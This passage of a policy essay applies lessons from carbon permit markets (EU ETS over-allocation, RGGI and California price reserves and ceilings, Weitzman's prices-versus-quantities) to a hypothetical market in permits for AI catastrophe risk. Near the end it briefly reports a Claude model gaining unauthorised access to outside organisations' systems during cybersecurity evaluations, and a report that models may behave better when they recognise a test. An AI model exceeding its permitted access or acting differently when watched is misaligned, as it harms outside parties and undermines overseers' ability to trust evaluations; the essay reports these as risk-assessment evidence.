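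Later research didn't settle the question. Ellerman and Joskow cite a simulation of power plants alone that found cuts of 88 million tonnes in 2005 and 59 million in 2006. The 2009 version of *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery) estimated over-allocation at 376 million permits over the three years and cuts at 107 million tonnes. The final version (Anderson and Di Maria, 2011) lowered the over-allocation estimate to about 280 million permits and raised the estimated cuts to 247 million tonnes. Both versions used verified emissions, yet estimated over-allocation fell from more than three times the cuts to only slightly more than the cuts.

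Weather and fuel prices matter here mainly because they are hard to predict. Ellerman and Joskow note that weather, fuel prices and economic growth can move emissions by 5% to 10%, several times the cut that governments were aiming for. In 2005, expensive gas pushed emissions up, while plentiful hydroelectric power in Scandinavia and a two-month strike in Finland's paper industry pushed them down. Because the cap was set so close to expected emissions, it could easily have ended up above actual emissions even if every company had reported honestly.

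### Why the price didn't stop at €15

The surplus lowered the price of first-phase permits, but the price fell to zero because the EU did not let companies save them for the second phase, which ran from 2008 to 2012. Second-phase permits stayed at around €20, and a first-phase permit would have been worth nearly as much if companies could have saved it for 2008. The EU prohibited this to keep any failure in the trial period from affecting the years when the Kyoto targets applied.

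The ban meant that first-phase permits had no use once companies had covered their emissions for 2007. Even a small surplus made the last permits worthless, while a small shortage would have led companies to bid against one another to avoid a fine of €40 a tonne. The price in the final year was therefore a poor guide to how hard it was to cut emissions.

### Repairs

For the second phase, the Commission could check national plans against each plant's verified emissions. It set a cap of 2.08 billion permits a year, according to the European Commission's *Emissions trading* (2007). On a comparable basis, this was about 13% below the first-phase cap and 6% below 2005 emissions. Nine countries challenged their totals in court. Companies could now save permits for later phases, and Ellerman and Joskow expected over-allocation to stop being an issue.

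Emissions fell by 3.06% in 2008, and the European Commission (2009) attributed much of the fall to the tighter cap, although a recession was also beginning. As the recession deepened, spare permits piled up again. The price didn't fall to zero this time because companies could save their permits, but the surplus remained on the market for years.

The EU eventually set up a Market Stability Reserve, which takes in surplus permits and releases them when supply is tight. Since 2023 it has also cancelled permits that it holds above a threshold, more than three billion so far, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). In October 2026 negotiators agreed to raise that threshold from 400 million to 700 million, so the reserve will keep more permits for times of shortage. The European Parliament backed the deal in November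 by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. A broader revision, which the Commission proposed in July, would also cover the reserve's rules, according to Teraz.sk's *Štáty EÚ sa dohodli na pozícii o úprave trhovej stabilizačnej rezervy* (2026).

### A price of zero in a market for risk

In the invented market, three developers would impose 1,600 units of risk without regulation. Suppose the true figure is only 950. A ceiling of 1,000 then restricts nobody, 50 permits are left over, and the price is zero.

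A small error in the estimate can be enough to bring the price to zero. With the example's costs, the price rises by $50,000 for each unit of risk that developers have to cut in total. A regulator that expected 1,020 units of unregulated risk would forecast a cut of 20 units and a price of $1m. If the unregulated risk were 4% lower than expected, the price would be zero.

That would be good news if the developers' systems really were that safe, but the price would also be zero if the assessors' method missed nine-tenths of the risk and the true total was 9,500 units instead of the assessed 950. Every developer would still hold enough permits, but the public would face more than nine times the risk that the ceiling was meant to allow.

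The EU's mistake came to light after 16 months of trading and one round of verified reports. Most plants calculated their emissions from the fuel they had burned, and outside verifiers checked the calculations. By contrast, a yearly inventory of AI risk would only repeat the assessors' estimates. The other possible evidence is a catastrophe, and at 9,500 units a year, the chance of seeing one would take about 73 years to reach 50%.

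A reserve like the EU's wouldn't help much either. It could cancel the 50 spare permits, which would lower the ceiling by 5% when the true risk was almost ten times too high.

Christoph finds the EU's history encouraging for his compute permits, since regulators tightened the cap after the crash and emissions fell. That lesson is fair for compute, which data centres can meter, but not for risk permits, because the EU tightened its cap using measurements that an AI regulator wouldn't have.

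The incentives to misreport would also be more complicated. EU companies stood to gain from exaggerating their past emissions. AI developers would gain from exaggerating their risk while the regulator was working out free allocations, and from understating it once they owed permits. If the regulator set the ceiling as a percentage of reported risk, both distortions would push the price towards zero. A ceiling based on what the public will accept, such as 0.1%, avoids the first distortion because it doesn't depend on what developers report.

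### How far apart the estimates are

In Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 21,000 units a year. A regulator would need to combine these estimates into one total. If the 18 catastrophes could only happen together, the total would still be about 21,000 units a year. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85% over five years, or about 316,000 units a year.

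Both totals use the same people's answers and take 10% for each risk. The fifteenfold gap comes entirely from how the figures are added up, and experts have no settled view on how to do that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field more generally.

| Figures compared | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|
| EU plants' permits and emissions, 2005 | 1.04 |
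| The same, including permits held in reserve | 1.08 |
| Eastern Europe's reported baseline, and the baseline that would mean no cuts | 1.14 |
| Two totals from the same AI risk survey | 15 |

The first two gaps were enough to make EU permits worthless. With AI, if the example's cost lines continued that far, cutting even the lower total to 1,000 units would raise the permit price to $1bn. But an assessor who thought the lower total was 22 times too high would put it at about 950 units, which is already below 1,000, so the price would be zero. An assessor could reasonably reach a much lower figure without disputing any of the experts' answers, because the survey counted $100bn in losses as a catastrophe and the assessor might count only an irreversible loss of human control.

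### A provisional ceiling

The EU intended its first phase as a trial, and an AI regulator could also start with one. A first period of one year would limit how long a badly set ceiling stayed in force. But Ellerman and Joskow found that the EU's short, self-contained period made price swings worse, because companies had so little time to use up an unexpected surplus. They recommend longer periods and letting companies save permits for later periods.

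Saving permits for later periods would be risky while the ceiling was still provisional. If the regulator later found that the first ceiling was too loose, the excess permits could be used in later periods and loosen those ceilings too. It would be safer to let permits from the trial period expire, even though their price would provide little information.

One year could show how much assessors disagree, though it couldn't reveal the true risk. The regulator could have several teams score every system without seeing one another's results. If their scores for developer B ranged from 400 to 600 units, a market might be workable. But if they ranged from 50 to 5,000, the number of permits B owed would depend mostly on which team scored its systems.

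The regulator could also start by issuing only 500 permits, and release the other 500 if the teams' scores were within a factor of two of each other. In the invented market, withholding half the permits would raise the price from $30m to $55m and the total cost of the cuts from $9bn to about $30bn. The 500-permit limit would keep true risk within 1,000 units if the method missed half the risk, but not if it missed nine-tenths. Teams that all used the same flawed method could also agree closely and still be wrong.

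Any later change should apply to the total number of permits and follow a rule that developers know in advance. The Commission wouldn't let governments revise individual plants' allocations after the fact, and Germany challenged this in court. Ellerman and Buchner explain that a company has less reason to cut emissions if it expects such revisions to take away its spare permits.

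## Price ceilings and permit reserves in the northeastern US and California carbon markets

A regulator can announce in advance that it will sell more permits when their price gets too high, as regulators do in the carbon markets of California and the northeastern states. Each extra permit loosens the cap. In those carbon markets, anyone can see by how much, because power plants and factories report their emissions. With permits for catastrophe risk, the only evidence would be the regulator's own sales records.

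### A price spike in Los Angeles

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, known as RECLAIM, began capping nitrogen oxides from power plants, refineries and factories around Los Angeles in 1994. Permits were plentiful and cheap at first, so many companies put off installing pollution controls. The cap fell each year and reached the level of actual emissions around the time of California's electricity crisis. In 2000 a shortage of imported hydroelectric power made the region's old gas plants run much more. The average price of a permit rose from about $4,300 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000. Companies had no unused permits saved from earlier years, because each permit was valid for only one year.

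In 2001 the local air regulator took the big power producers out of the market and ordered them to install controls. It charged them $15,000 for every ton they emitted above their permits and planned to spend the money on emission cuts elsewhere. The fee was in effect a price limit, added during an emergency for the companies that had caused most of the shortage. Later carbon markets had price limits in their rules before they were needed.

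Such relief is harder to justify for AI, because a developer that can't afford permits for a new model can usually wait a year, whereas Los Angeles couldn't switch off its power plants without blackouts. Models already in service are more like the power plants, since hospitals and other customers may depend on them.

### Fees, safety valves and collars

*Effluent Charges and Licenses Under Uncertainty* (1976), by the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence, proposes combining permits with a fee and a subsidy. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits, charges companies a fee for each unit of pollution not covered by a permit, and pays them a smaller subsidy for each unused permit. Nobody would pay more than the fee for a permit or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the price stays between the two. A well-chosen combination can't do worse than a plain cap or a plain tax, because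 both are special cases of it. The system is a cap when the fee is extremely high and there is no subsidy, and a tax when the fee and subsidy are equal.

A *price ceiling*, or safety valve, is the fee alone: the regulator sells as many extra permits as buyers want at a fixed price. A *price collar* adds a floor, usually a minimum price at auction. (A floor that applied to every sale would have kept the EU price from falling to zero in 2007.)

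The importance of the price floor is easy to underestimate. In the invented market, developers cut 20 units of risk for every $1m added to the permit price. Suppose the regulator issues 1,000 permits, and the developers' risk without regulation is equally likely to be 1,200 or 2,000 units.

| Rule | Price if unregulated risk is 1,200 or 2,000 | Risk taken (units) | Average risk (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
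| Fixed cap | $10m or $50m | 1,000 or 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling of $40m | $10m or $40m | 1,000 or 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Ceiling of $40m and floor of $20m | $20m or $40m | 800 or 1,200 | 1,000 |

A price ceiling alone can only add risk. The price floor offsets this in years when cuts are cheap, because the regulator leaves 200 permits unsold. Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn made a similar case for carbon in *A Symmetric Safety Valve* (2010). They also warned that a ceiling alone lowers the price investors expect, which weakens the incentive to develop cleaner technology. For AI, it would weaken the incentive to invest in safety research.

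### The northeastern states' reserve

In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), eleven states from Maine to Virginia cap carbon dioxide from power plants. RGGI has a *cost containment reserve* rather than a price ceiling. The reserve is a limited stock of extra permits that the states sell when the price reaches a trigger. If bidders at a quarterly auction seek more permits at prices above the trigger than are on offer, the organisers add permits from the reserve, but never sell them below the trigger price.

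Reserve permits are a fixed supply, separate from the annual cap and added on top of it, as JD Supra's *Sold-Out RGGI Auction Triggers Cost Containment Reserve (Which Sells Out, Too)* explains in its account of the first release. The states have sold permits from the reserve at seven auctions.

| Auction | Reserve permits sold | Trigger price | Auction price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 5m | $4.00 | $4.00 |
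| September 2015 | 10m | $6.00 | $6.02 |
| December 2021 | 3.9m | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| December 2023 | about 5.5m | $14.88 | $14.88 |
| March 2024 | 8.4m | $15.92 | $16.00 |
| March 2025 | 8.1m | $17.03 | $19.76 |
| March 2026 | 7.8m | $18.22 | $24.99 |

The 2021 release came in the year Virginia first joined and was only the third, according to RTO Insider's *RGGI Price Hits Record High, Jumps 40% over Last Auction*. In 2021 and 2023 the reserve was large enough to hold the price at the trigger. Since then it has sold out at the first auction of every year. *March RGGI Carbon Tax Jumped 26% in One Year* (2026), a post on Bacon's Rebellion, a blog critical of the scheme, puts the March 2025 sale at more than eight million permits, which drained that year's reserve.

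The latest release shows how little a small reserve can do to limit prices. RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026) reports that 52 bidders sought 3.3 times the 18.2 million permits initially offered. They also bought the entire reserve, but the price still ended 37% above the trigger. The reserve was empty by the June auction, when the price reached $35.00, almost twice the trigger, according to RGGI's *Auction 72 Market Monitor Report* (2026). Nine months earlier, permits had sold for $22.25 (RGGI, 2025).

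The states will enlarge the reserve from 2027. According to RGGI, it will have two tiers of about 11.75 million permits each, with trigger prices of $19.50 and $29.25 that rise by 7% a year. A price as high as June's would open both tiers. The states are also raising the minimum auction price from $2.69 in 2026 to $9, and will remove any unsold permits from circulation. At present they can only hold back a limited number of permits when prices are low.

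The cap will fall from 69.8 million tons in 2027 to about 9 million in 2037, roughly 89% below its 2025 level, but the reserve will stay the same size. If the first tier sells out every year, the supply of permits in 2037 will be only 74% below the 2025 cap. If both tiers sell out, it will be only 60% below, and the states will sell 23.5 million reserve permits that year, more than two and a half times as many as the cap provides. *Resources*, the magazine of an environmental economics institute, describes RGGI's supply as designed to respond to prices, so it is fair to call the cap plus the reserve the real cap as long as the states publish both numbers, which they do.

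### California's floor, reserve and ceiling

California has both a permit reserve and a true price ceiling. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the market, lists the prices since 2021 for the reserve's two tiers and the ceiling on its page *Cost Containment Information*. All three prices rise each year by 5% plus inflation.

| Price step | Price in 2026 | What the state sells at that price |
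|---|---|---|
| Auction floor | $27.94 | Nothing below this price |
| First reserve tier | $65.31 | 66.8m permits |
| Second reserve tier | $83.92 | 89.5m permits |
| Ceiling | $102.52 | As many permits as companies need to comply |

CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) lists the number of permits in each tier. California takes its reserve permits from under the cap, so selling them doesn't raise the total number of permits the state has planned to issue over the years. Selling them can still raise emissions in the year companies use them.

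California can hold a ceiling sale only after the reserve is empty. It first sells any permits left in a separate account, then creates new "price ceiling units" to meet the remaining demand (CARB 2025). Under the 2024 rules (reproduced by Justia), only regulated companies that are short of permits for the next deadline can take part, and each may buy only enough to cover its shortfall. The units can't be traded or saved. An AI regulator would need these restrictions too, or a developer could stock up at the ceiling price before launching a more dangerous system.

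At the ceiling, California's scheme would work like a tax, with a fixed price and no limit on emissions. The Independent Emissions Market Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the state on its market, wrote that unlimited units would "inherently eliminate the cap on pollution". When legislators created the ceiling in 2017, they tried to prevent this by requiring the state to spend the money from each unit on cutting at least one tonne of emissions elsewhere. The cuts had to be real, permanent, verifiable and additional to anything the law already required.

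In 2025 the legislature dropped that promise. The new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1207* (2025), sends the money to a fund that legislators can spend on rebates, household energy costs and other purposes. They can still buy matching cuts but are not required to. The promise was easy to give up because electricity bills were a pressing concern, while the ceiling was a distant prospect and had not yet damaged the cap.

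No company has ever bought permits from the reserve or at the price ceiling. CARB's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026) reports that the agency had offered five reserve sales by August 2024 because auction prices were high, and that no qualified buyer had applied. Staff proposed offering fewer such sales and moving another 13.7 million permits from the post-2030 caps into the first tier. California's amended rules took effect on 1 September 2026, according to CARB's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026). They remove about 118 million permits from the 2027–2030 caps, according to ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets. Having fewer permits should push prices toward the higher price steps, but prices are still far below them. The November 2026 auction cleared at $32.88, less than a third of the ceiling,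 according to Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026).

### Breaking the ceiling without breaking a rule

In the invented market, a risk ceiling of 1,000 units leads to a permit price of $30m. Suppose the government decides this is too expensive and promises to sell extra permits at $20m each.

This cuts risk by only 400 units, as a tax of $20m would, but the risk ceiling requires a cut of 600. That leaves A with 600 units, B with 400 and C with 200. The developers need 1,200 permits but the regulator has issued only 1,000, so it sells them another 200 for $4bn. The annual chance of catastrophe is now 0.12%, although the legal limit is still 0.1%.

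Each developer holds a permit for every unit of its assessed risk, so nobody has broken a rule and the regulator can truthfully report 100% compliance. A carbon market could also have full compliance, but outsiders could add up the measured emissions and compare them with the cap. They couldn't check for the extra 0.02% of risk this way, because it produces nothing they could measure. Even ten years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely at 0.12% as at 0.1%.

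The excess also has no natural limit, because once the price reaches the ceiling, the public bears every further unit of unregulated risk. If more capable models raised that risk from 1,600 units to 2,000, developers would still cut only 400, since cutting more would cost more than buying permits at the ceiling price. The actual risk would then be 1,600 units, and the regulator would sell 600 extra permits to cover it.

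### How often the price would hit a limit

In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2019), Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and colleagues give a reason to expect that breaches would be too common to tolerate. They studied what prices someone could have forecast for California's market before it opened. Economic growth, weather and other climate policies created much more uncertainty about future emissions than companies could offset with the cuts they would make at a politically acceptable price. Borenstein and his colleagues concluded that the price would most likely end up at the floor or the ceiling.

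California's experience fits this fairly well. *Prices sag in California's latest carbon auction* (von Kaenel and Mulkern, 2026) reported that companies paid only the minimum price in February 2026 and left some permits unsold. According to one comment in CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*, prices have historically stayed closer to the floor than to the reserve tiers or the ceiling. But they haven't always been at the floor, and CARB's staff found that auction prices reached 60% of the first tier's price more often than the staff had expected.

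The problem would be worse in a market for risk, because estimates are much less certain. Suppose the invented market has a floor of $10m and a ceiling of $50m, and the price can settle between them only if unregulated risk is between 1,200 and 2,000 units. Suppose also that the regulator's middle forecast is 1,600 units, with a 95% range from 160 to 16,000 and uncertainty that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The price then has about a 40% chance of being at the floor, a 42% chance of being at the ceiling and only a 17% chance of being in between.

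At the top of that range, the regulator would have to sell 14,000 extra permits, and the risk would be 1.5% a year, fifteen times the legal limit. So the size of the breach would depend mostly on how dangerous AI turned out to be, and little on the price politicians had argued over.

### When a price beats a cap

Economists have a standard reason not to worry about moderate breaches. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) considers a regulator that doesn't know exactly what cuts will cost. A cap fixes the amount of pollution but may force companies to pay far too much for the last cut, while a tax fixes that cost but may lead to too much pollution. Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on how quickly the marginal cost of cuts rises compared with how quickly their marginal benefit falls.

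If marginal costs rise faster, a tax is better, because an error in the quantity does less damage than an error in the price. If marginal benefits fall faster, as they do near a threshold where a lake suddenly dies, a cap is better. With straight lines, and uncertain costs that are unrelated to the uncertain benefits, the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*².

Here *c* is the rate at which marginal cost rises with each unit cut, *b* is the rate at which marginal benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of marginal cost.

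Expected harm is proportional to the probability of a given catastrophe, so each unit of probability cut prevents the same amount of expected harm. The marginal benefit is therefore constant, *b* is zero, and the tax always performs better than permits.

If a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion, each unit of risk is worth $30m. Suppose marginal costs are equally likely to turn out $10m higher or lower than expected. Under the cap, developers cut 600 units either way, and the last one costs $40m or $20m. Under a tax of $30m per unit, they cut only 400 units when costs are high, which avoids 200 cuts that would have cost more than they were worth. When costs are low, they cut 800, and the extra 200 cost less than they are worth. Each adjustment is worth $1bn, which matches the formula with *c* at $0.05m and σ at $10m.

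Over short periods, each ton of carbon does about the same harm, since one year's emissions barely change the amount already in the atmosphere. In a 2002 simulation of climate policy, William Pizer found that the best tax would bring five times the expected benefit of the best cap. In Roberts and Spence's system, if every unit does the same harm, the ideal fee and subsidy are equal, so the permits no longer limit emissions and the system works like a tax.

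By this reasoning, whether the breach in the invented market is good or bad depends on how much the catastrophe would cost. The $20m ceiling saves developers $5bn in safety costs and adds 200 units of risk. If the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the extra risk does $4bn of expected harm, so the public and the developers together are $1bn better off. At $30 trillion, the expected harm is $6bn and they are $1bn worse off. The savings equal the expected harm at $25 trillion.

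### What the calculation leaves out

Weitzman's criterion settles the matter only for someone who accepts that money saved by developers can make up for risk imposed on everyone else. Many people would instead see the 0.1% as the most risk a government may let companies impose on a public that never agreed to it. On that view, the government has no right to sell the 1,001st permit at any price, just as it can't sell exemptions from the law against dangerous driving. The whole population would also bear the extra risk even though most of the savings go to the buyers.

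The 0.1% limit is somewhat arbitrary, which weakens this objection, since it would be odd for 1,000 units to be legitimate and 1,001 unjust. But many legitimate limits, such as speed limits and the age of majority, are arbitrary in the same way. The objection faces a more serious problem if the public chose 0.1% with cost in mind. If legislators picked that figure because they expected it to cost $9bn a year, they might well have picked a higher one had they expected $25bn.

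A second difficulty is that nobody knows what the catastrophe would cost. A unit of risk is worth $1,000 for an event at SB 53's damage threshold, but $80bn for the death of all eight billion people, with each life valued at $10m. A price ceiling of $20m is 20,000 times too high in the first case and 4,000 times too low in the second. The regulator could use the average harm, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour a cap on risk, but the average depends mostly on the worst outcomes, whose probability and value are the most disputed. A cap would at least spare the regulator from putting a price on human extinction, though whoever sets it must still judge how bad extinction would be.

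The formula also assumes that costs and benefits are uncorrelated. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a cap becomes more attractive when the two tend to rise together. This could easily happen with AI, because a sudden jump in capabilities might make safeguards more expensive and any catastrophe worse. If each unit of cuts were worth $10m more in exactly the years when it cost $10m more, and $10m less in the cheap years, then the best amount to cut would be 600 units every year. The cap would beat the $30m tax by $1bn a year, reversing the earlier result. A price ceiling would then release extra permits in the years when they did the most harm.

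British nuclear regulators offer a way to combine the two views. They weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it when the risk falls between their limits for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. An AI regulator could similarly give the market some flexibility by selling developers extra permits at a high price once the total reaches 1,000 units. To protect the public, it would sell none beyond 1,200 units at any price.

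### A reserve inside the cap or on top of it

This arrangement is a limited reserve like RGGI's, which adds permits beyond the cap, whereas California fills its reserve with permits from under the cap. The table compares the two kinds of reserve with a fixed cap and with a price ceiling at which permit sales are unlimited. It covers an ordinary year with 1,600 units of unregulated risk and a surge year with 2,000.

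| Rule | Ordinary year: price and risk | Surge year: price and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 1,000 | $30m, 1,000 units | $50m, 1,000 units |
| Unlimited extra permits at $20m | $20m, 1,200 units | $20m, 1,600 units |
| Reserve of 200 on top of the cap, sold from $20m | $20m, 1,200 units | $40m, 1,200 units |
| Reserve of 200 from under the cap, sold from $35m | $35m, 900 units | $50m, 1,000 units |

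In the ordinary year, the reserve of extra permits above the cap keeps the price from rising past the ceiling. In the surge year, the reserve runs out, as RGGI's did in March 2026, and the price rises. Developers then pay more than they would if the regulator sold unlimited permits at the ceiling price, but the public faces 400 fewer units of risk.

If the reserve is taken from under the cap, the total never exceeds 1,000 units. In ordinary years, the regulator holds back permits that developers would otherwise use, which raises the cost of safety work from $9bn to about $12bn. This reserve gives no relief in the surge year, because once the regulator has released all of it, the market has the same number of permits as under the fixed cap.

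Letting unsold permits accumulate would help somewhat. California does this, and its reserve permits never expire. If the AI regulator did the same, after four ordinary years it would have 400 permits left over, plus the 200 held back in year five. If demand surged that year, it could keep the price at $35m by selling 500 of them. The five-year total would be 4,900 units, within the cap, but the risk in year five would be 1,300 units. People living through that year could object, just as they could if developers had saved permits and used them then.

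### Buying cuts elsewhere

A regulator that made California's original promise would have to buy 200 units of risk reduction outside the permit market. It might pay hospitals and power companies to fix software flaws, or laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material. It would have $20m from each extra permit, so the plan would work only if outside cuts cost no more than that.

The advisory committee's comparison of options for California suggests how hard it would be to match every unit sold at the ceiling price with an equal reduction in AI risk. Subsidies for electric vehicles and heat pumps would help households, but they may cost more per tonne than the ceiling price, and some buyers would have bought them anyway. Conservation agreements on forest land might be cheap enough to match every unit. Existing carbon offsets, credits for cuts outside the market, would be the easiest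 to arrange, but the committee has doubted their quality for years. Every AI equivalent would need its own estimate of the risk it prevented. If the regulator's estimates were double the true figures, buying 200 units of reductions would remove only 100, and the total would be 1,100 instead of 1,000.

Timing matters more for risk than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so removing another tonne two years later still undoes most of the harm. But lowering the chance of a catastrophe in 2029 does not help people who would have died in a catastrophe in 2027. The regulator would therefore have to buy risk reductions before selling extra permits, and sell only as many permits as those reductions offset, which would turn the unlimited supply at the ceiling price into another limited reserve.

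### Lower caps in later years

The regulator could also subtract any extra permits from the next year's cap. RGGI did something similar when it lowered its caps for several years to offset the permits that companies had saved, though its rules from 2027 don't include this adjustment.

This can correct an occasional bad year, but it fails if the price ceiling is permanently below the price needed to keep demand within the cap. That is the case in the invented market, where demand at $20m is 1,200 permits every year.

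| Year | Permits issued after subtracting last year's extra sales | Extra permits sold at $20m | Risk taken (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The official cap falls to zero in six years, but the risk does not change. To repay the debt, the regulator would have to raise the price ceiling at the same time, which the developers had been trying to avoid.

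### Publishing the count

The easiest remedy is to publish how many extra permits the regulator has sold. RGGI does so after every auction. Its chart of future caps also shows the totals if one or both reserve tiers are sold, so readers can see in advance the highest total the rules allow.

An AI regulator could do the same by announcing two figures in advance, such as 0.1% for the permits it issues and 0.12% if it also sells the whole reserve. It could not announce a second figure if it sold unlimited permits at a ceiling price. It should also report the total as a probability each year, for example "the permitted chance of catastrophe was 0.12%, not 0.1%", because most people would not understand from "200 reserve permits sold" that the limit had risen. The published figure would still be an assessed risk, and could be wrong by far more than the 200 units added from the reserve.

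## When a released model's estimated risk is revised upward

A developer buys permits for a released model based on an estimate of its risk, and later tests may show that the estimate was too low. A *true-up* corrects the number of permits the developer owes. If the correction is large enough, the whole market may not have enough permits to cover it.

### Real revisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic publishes risk ratings for its models and has publicly corrected one of them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. A later Anthropic assessment rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for" previous models. These ratings describe successive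 models, so a higher one doesn't mean the earlier ones were wrong.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic revised its rating of the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

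Anthropic then had a model search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The risk rating still went up. A true-up would have to work the same way, because the chance of a disaster in those months was higher than the company had thought, whether or not one happened.

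Nobody can convert this correction into permits, because a regulator would need to know whether it meant 10 units or 1,000. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the labels "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

OpenAI made two of its recent revisions before release, when they were less disruptive because no customers depended on the systems yet. In August 2026 it determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned run of that type on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported.

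### One developer short of 1,000 permits

In the invented market, A holds permits for 500 units, B for 350 and C for 150. Suppose new tests on 1 July show that A's model carries 1,500 units of risk a year and has done so since January. A needs another 1,000 permits to keep the model in service all year, which is the total number the regulator issues.

The shortfall is smaller if A withdraws the model at once, or if the regulator applies the new figure only from July.

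| A's response on 1 July | New figure applies from | Permits A owes for the year | Compared with the 500 it holds | Actual total for all three (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model in service | January | 1,500 | 1,000 short | 2,000 |
| Keeps the model in service | July | 1,000 | 500 short | 2,000 |
| Withdraws the model | January | 750 | 250 short | 1,250 |
| Withdraws the model | July | 250 | 250 to spare | 1,250 |

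In the last case, A took three times as much risk as it paid for in the first half of the year, and it can now sell 250 permits. The regulator should at least cancel those.

By the end of June, A's model had used 750 units and B's and C's models 250, so together they had already reached the year's ceiling. To stay within it, all three developers would have to switch off their models until January, although nothing about B's or C's model had changed.

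If A wants to run the model again next year, it has to make the model safer, because it can't buy enough permits to cover the revised risk. Even if B and C sold all their permits and closed, A would have 1,000 permits for 1,500 units. (A price ceiling would supply the other 500 only by raising the legal limit.) Suppose the revision adds 1,000 units without changing what the next unit costs A to remove, and each developer starts with the same permits as before. Trading would then raise the permit price from $30m to $86.7m. A would cut its risk to 933 units, B would cut to 67, and C would sell all its permits and close. The total cost of the cuts would rise from $9bn to $65bn.

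The total would return to 1,000 units at the lowest possible cost, but the developer whose model proved most dangerous would hold 93% of the permits.

Withdrawal is faster. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension followed a legal order rather than a new risk estimate, but it shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model from all its users at very short notice. A regulator relying on this would need the power to order a withdrawal, and hospitals and other customers would need a fallback.

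### One flawed method, three shortages

Now suppose instead that assessors discover their evaluation method misses half the risk in every system. A's figure rises from 500 to 1,000, B's from 350 to 700 and C's from 150 to 300. The total is again 2,000 units, and every developer needs twice as many permits as it has.

In the first case, A could buy at least some of the permits it needed from B and C. Here, any permit A buys makes a rival's shortage worse by the same amount. Trading helps when one developer has too few permits and another has too many, as might happen if errors in their estimates were independent, but it can't create permits when everyone is short at once.

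The only remedies are to reduce the risk or raise the ceiling. If safeguards remove the same share of risk as before, the revision has the same effect as halving the supply of permits, which would raise the yearly cost of reducing risk from $9bn to about $30bn. The permit price would settle at $27.5m, slightly lower than before, because a safeguard that used to save one permit would now save two. Until developers had time to add safeguards, the price could go much higher, since their only other option would be to shut models down.

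A new test can raise the estimated risk of several models at once. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new tests had found its models Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 easier to misuse for harm in some settings where they controlled a computer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, "may be more prevalent than we believe". If models behave better when they recognise a test, every developer that relies on similar tests could have underestimated its models' risk.

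One company's disclosure can also lead another to discover incidents of its own. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic reported them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

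### Seller and buyer liability

In the invented market, A started with 600 permits and sold 100 because its safeguards seemed to have reduced its risk to 500 units. If the safeguards turn out not to work, either A or its customers could bear the loss.

Under seller liability, the permits that A sold remain valid and A owes the whole shortfall. Under buyer liability, the regulator cancels the permits that A sold, so B and C are each 50 permits short. Even if the regulator gave those 100 permits back to A, A would still need another 900.

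Rehdanz and Tol (2002), in *On National and International Trade in Greenhouse Gas Emission Permits*, explain that seller liability would normally apply within a country, because a firm that has sold too many permits must answer to its own regulator. Buyer liability becomes relevant when permits are sold abroad and the buyer's regulator doubts that the seller's regulator enforces its rules. Buyers then have a reason to investigate sellers, and Rehdanz and Tol expect a "carbon rating" similar to a credit rating to emerge.

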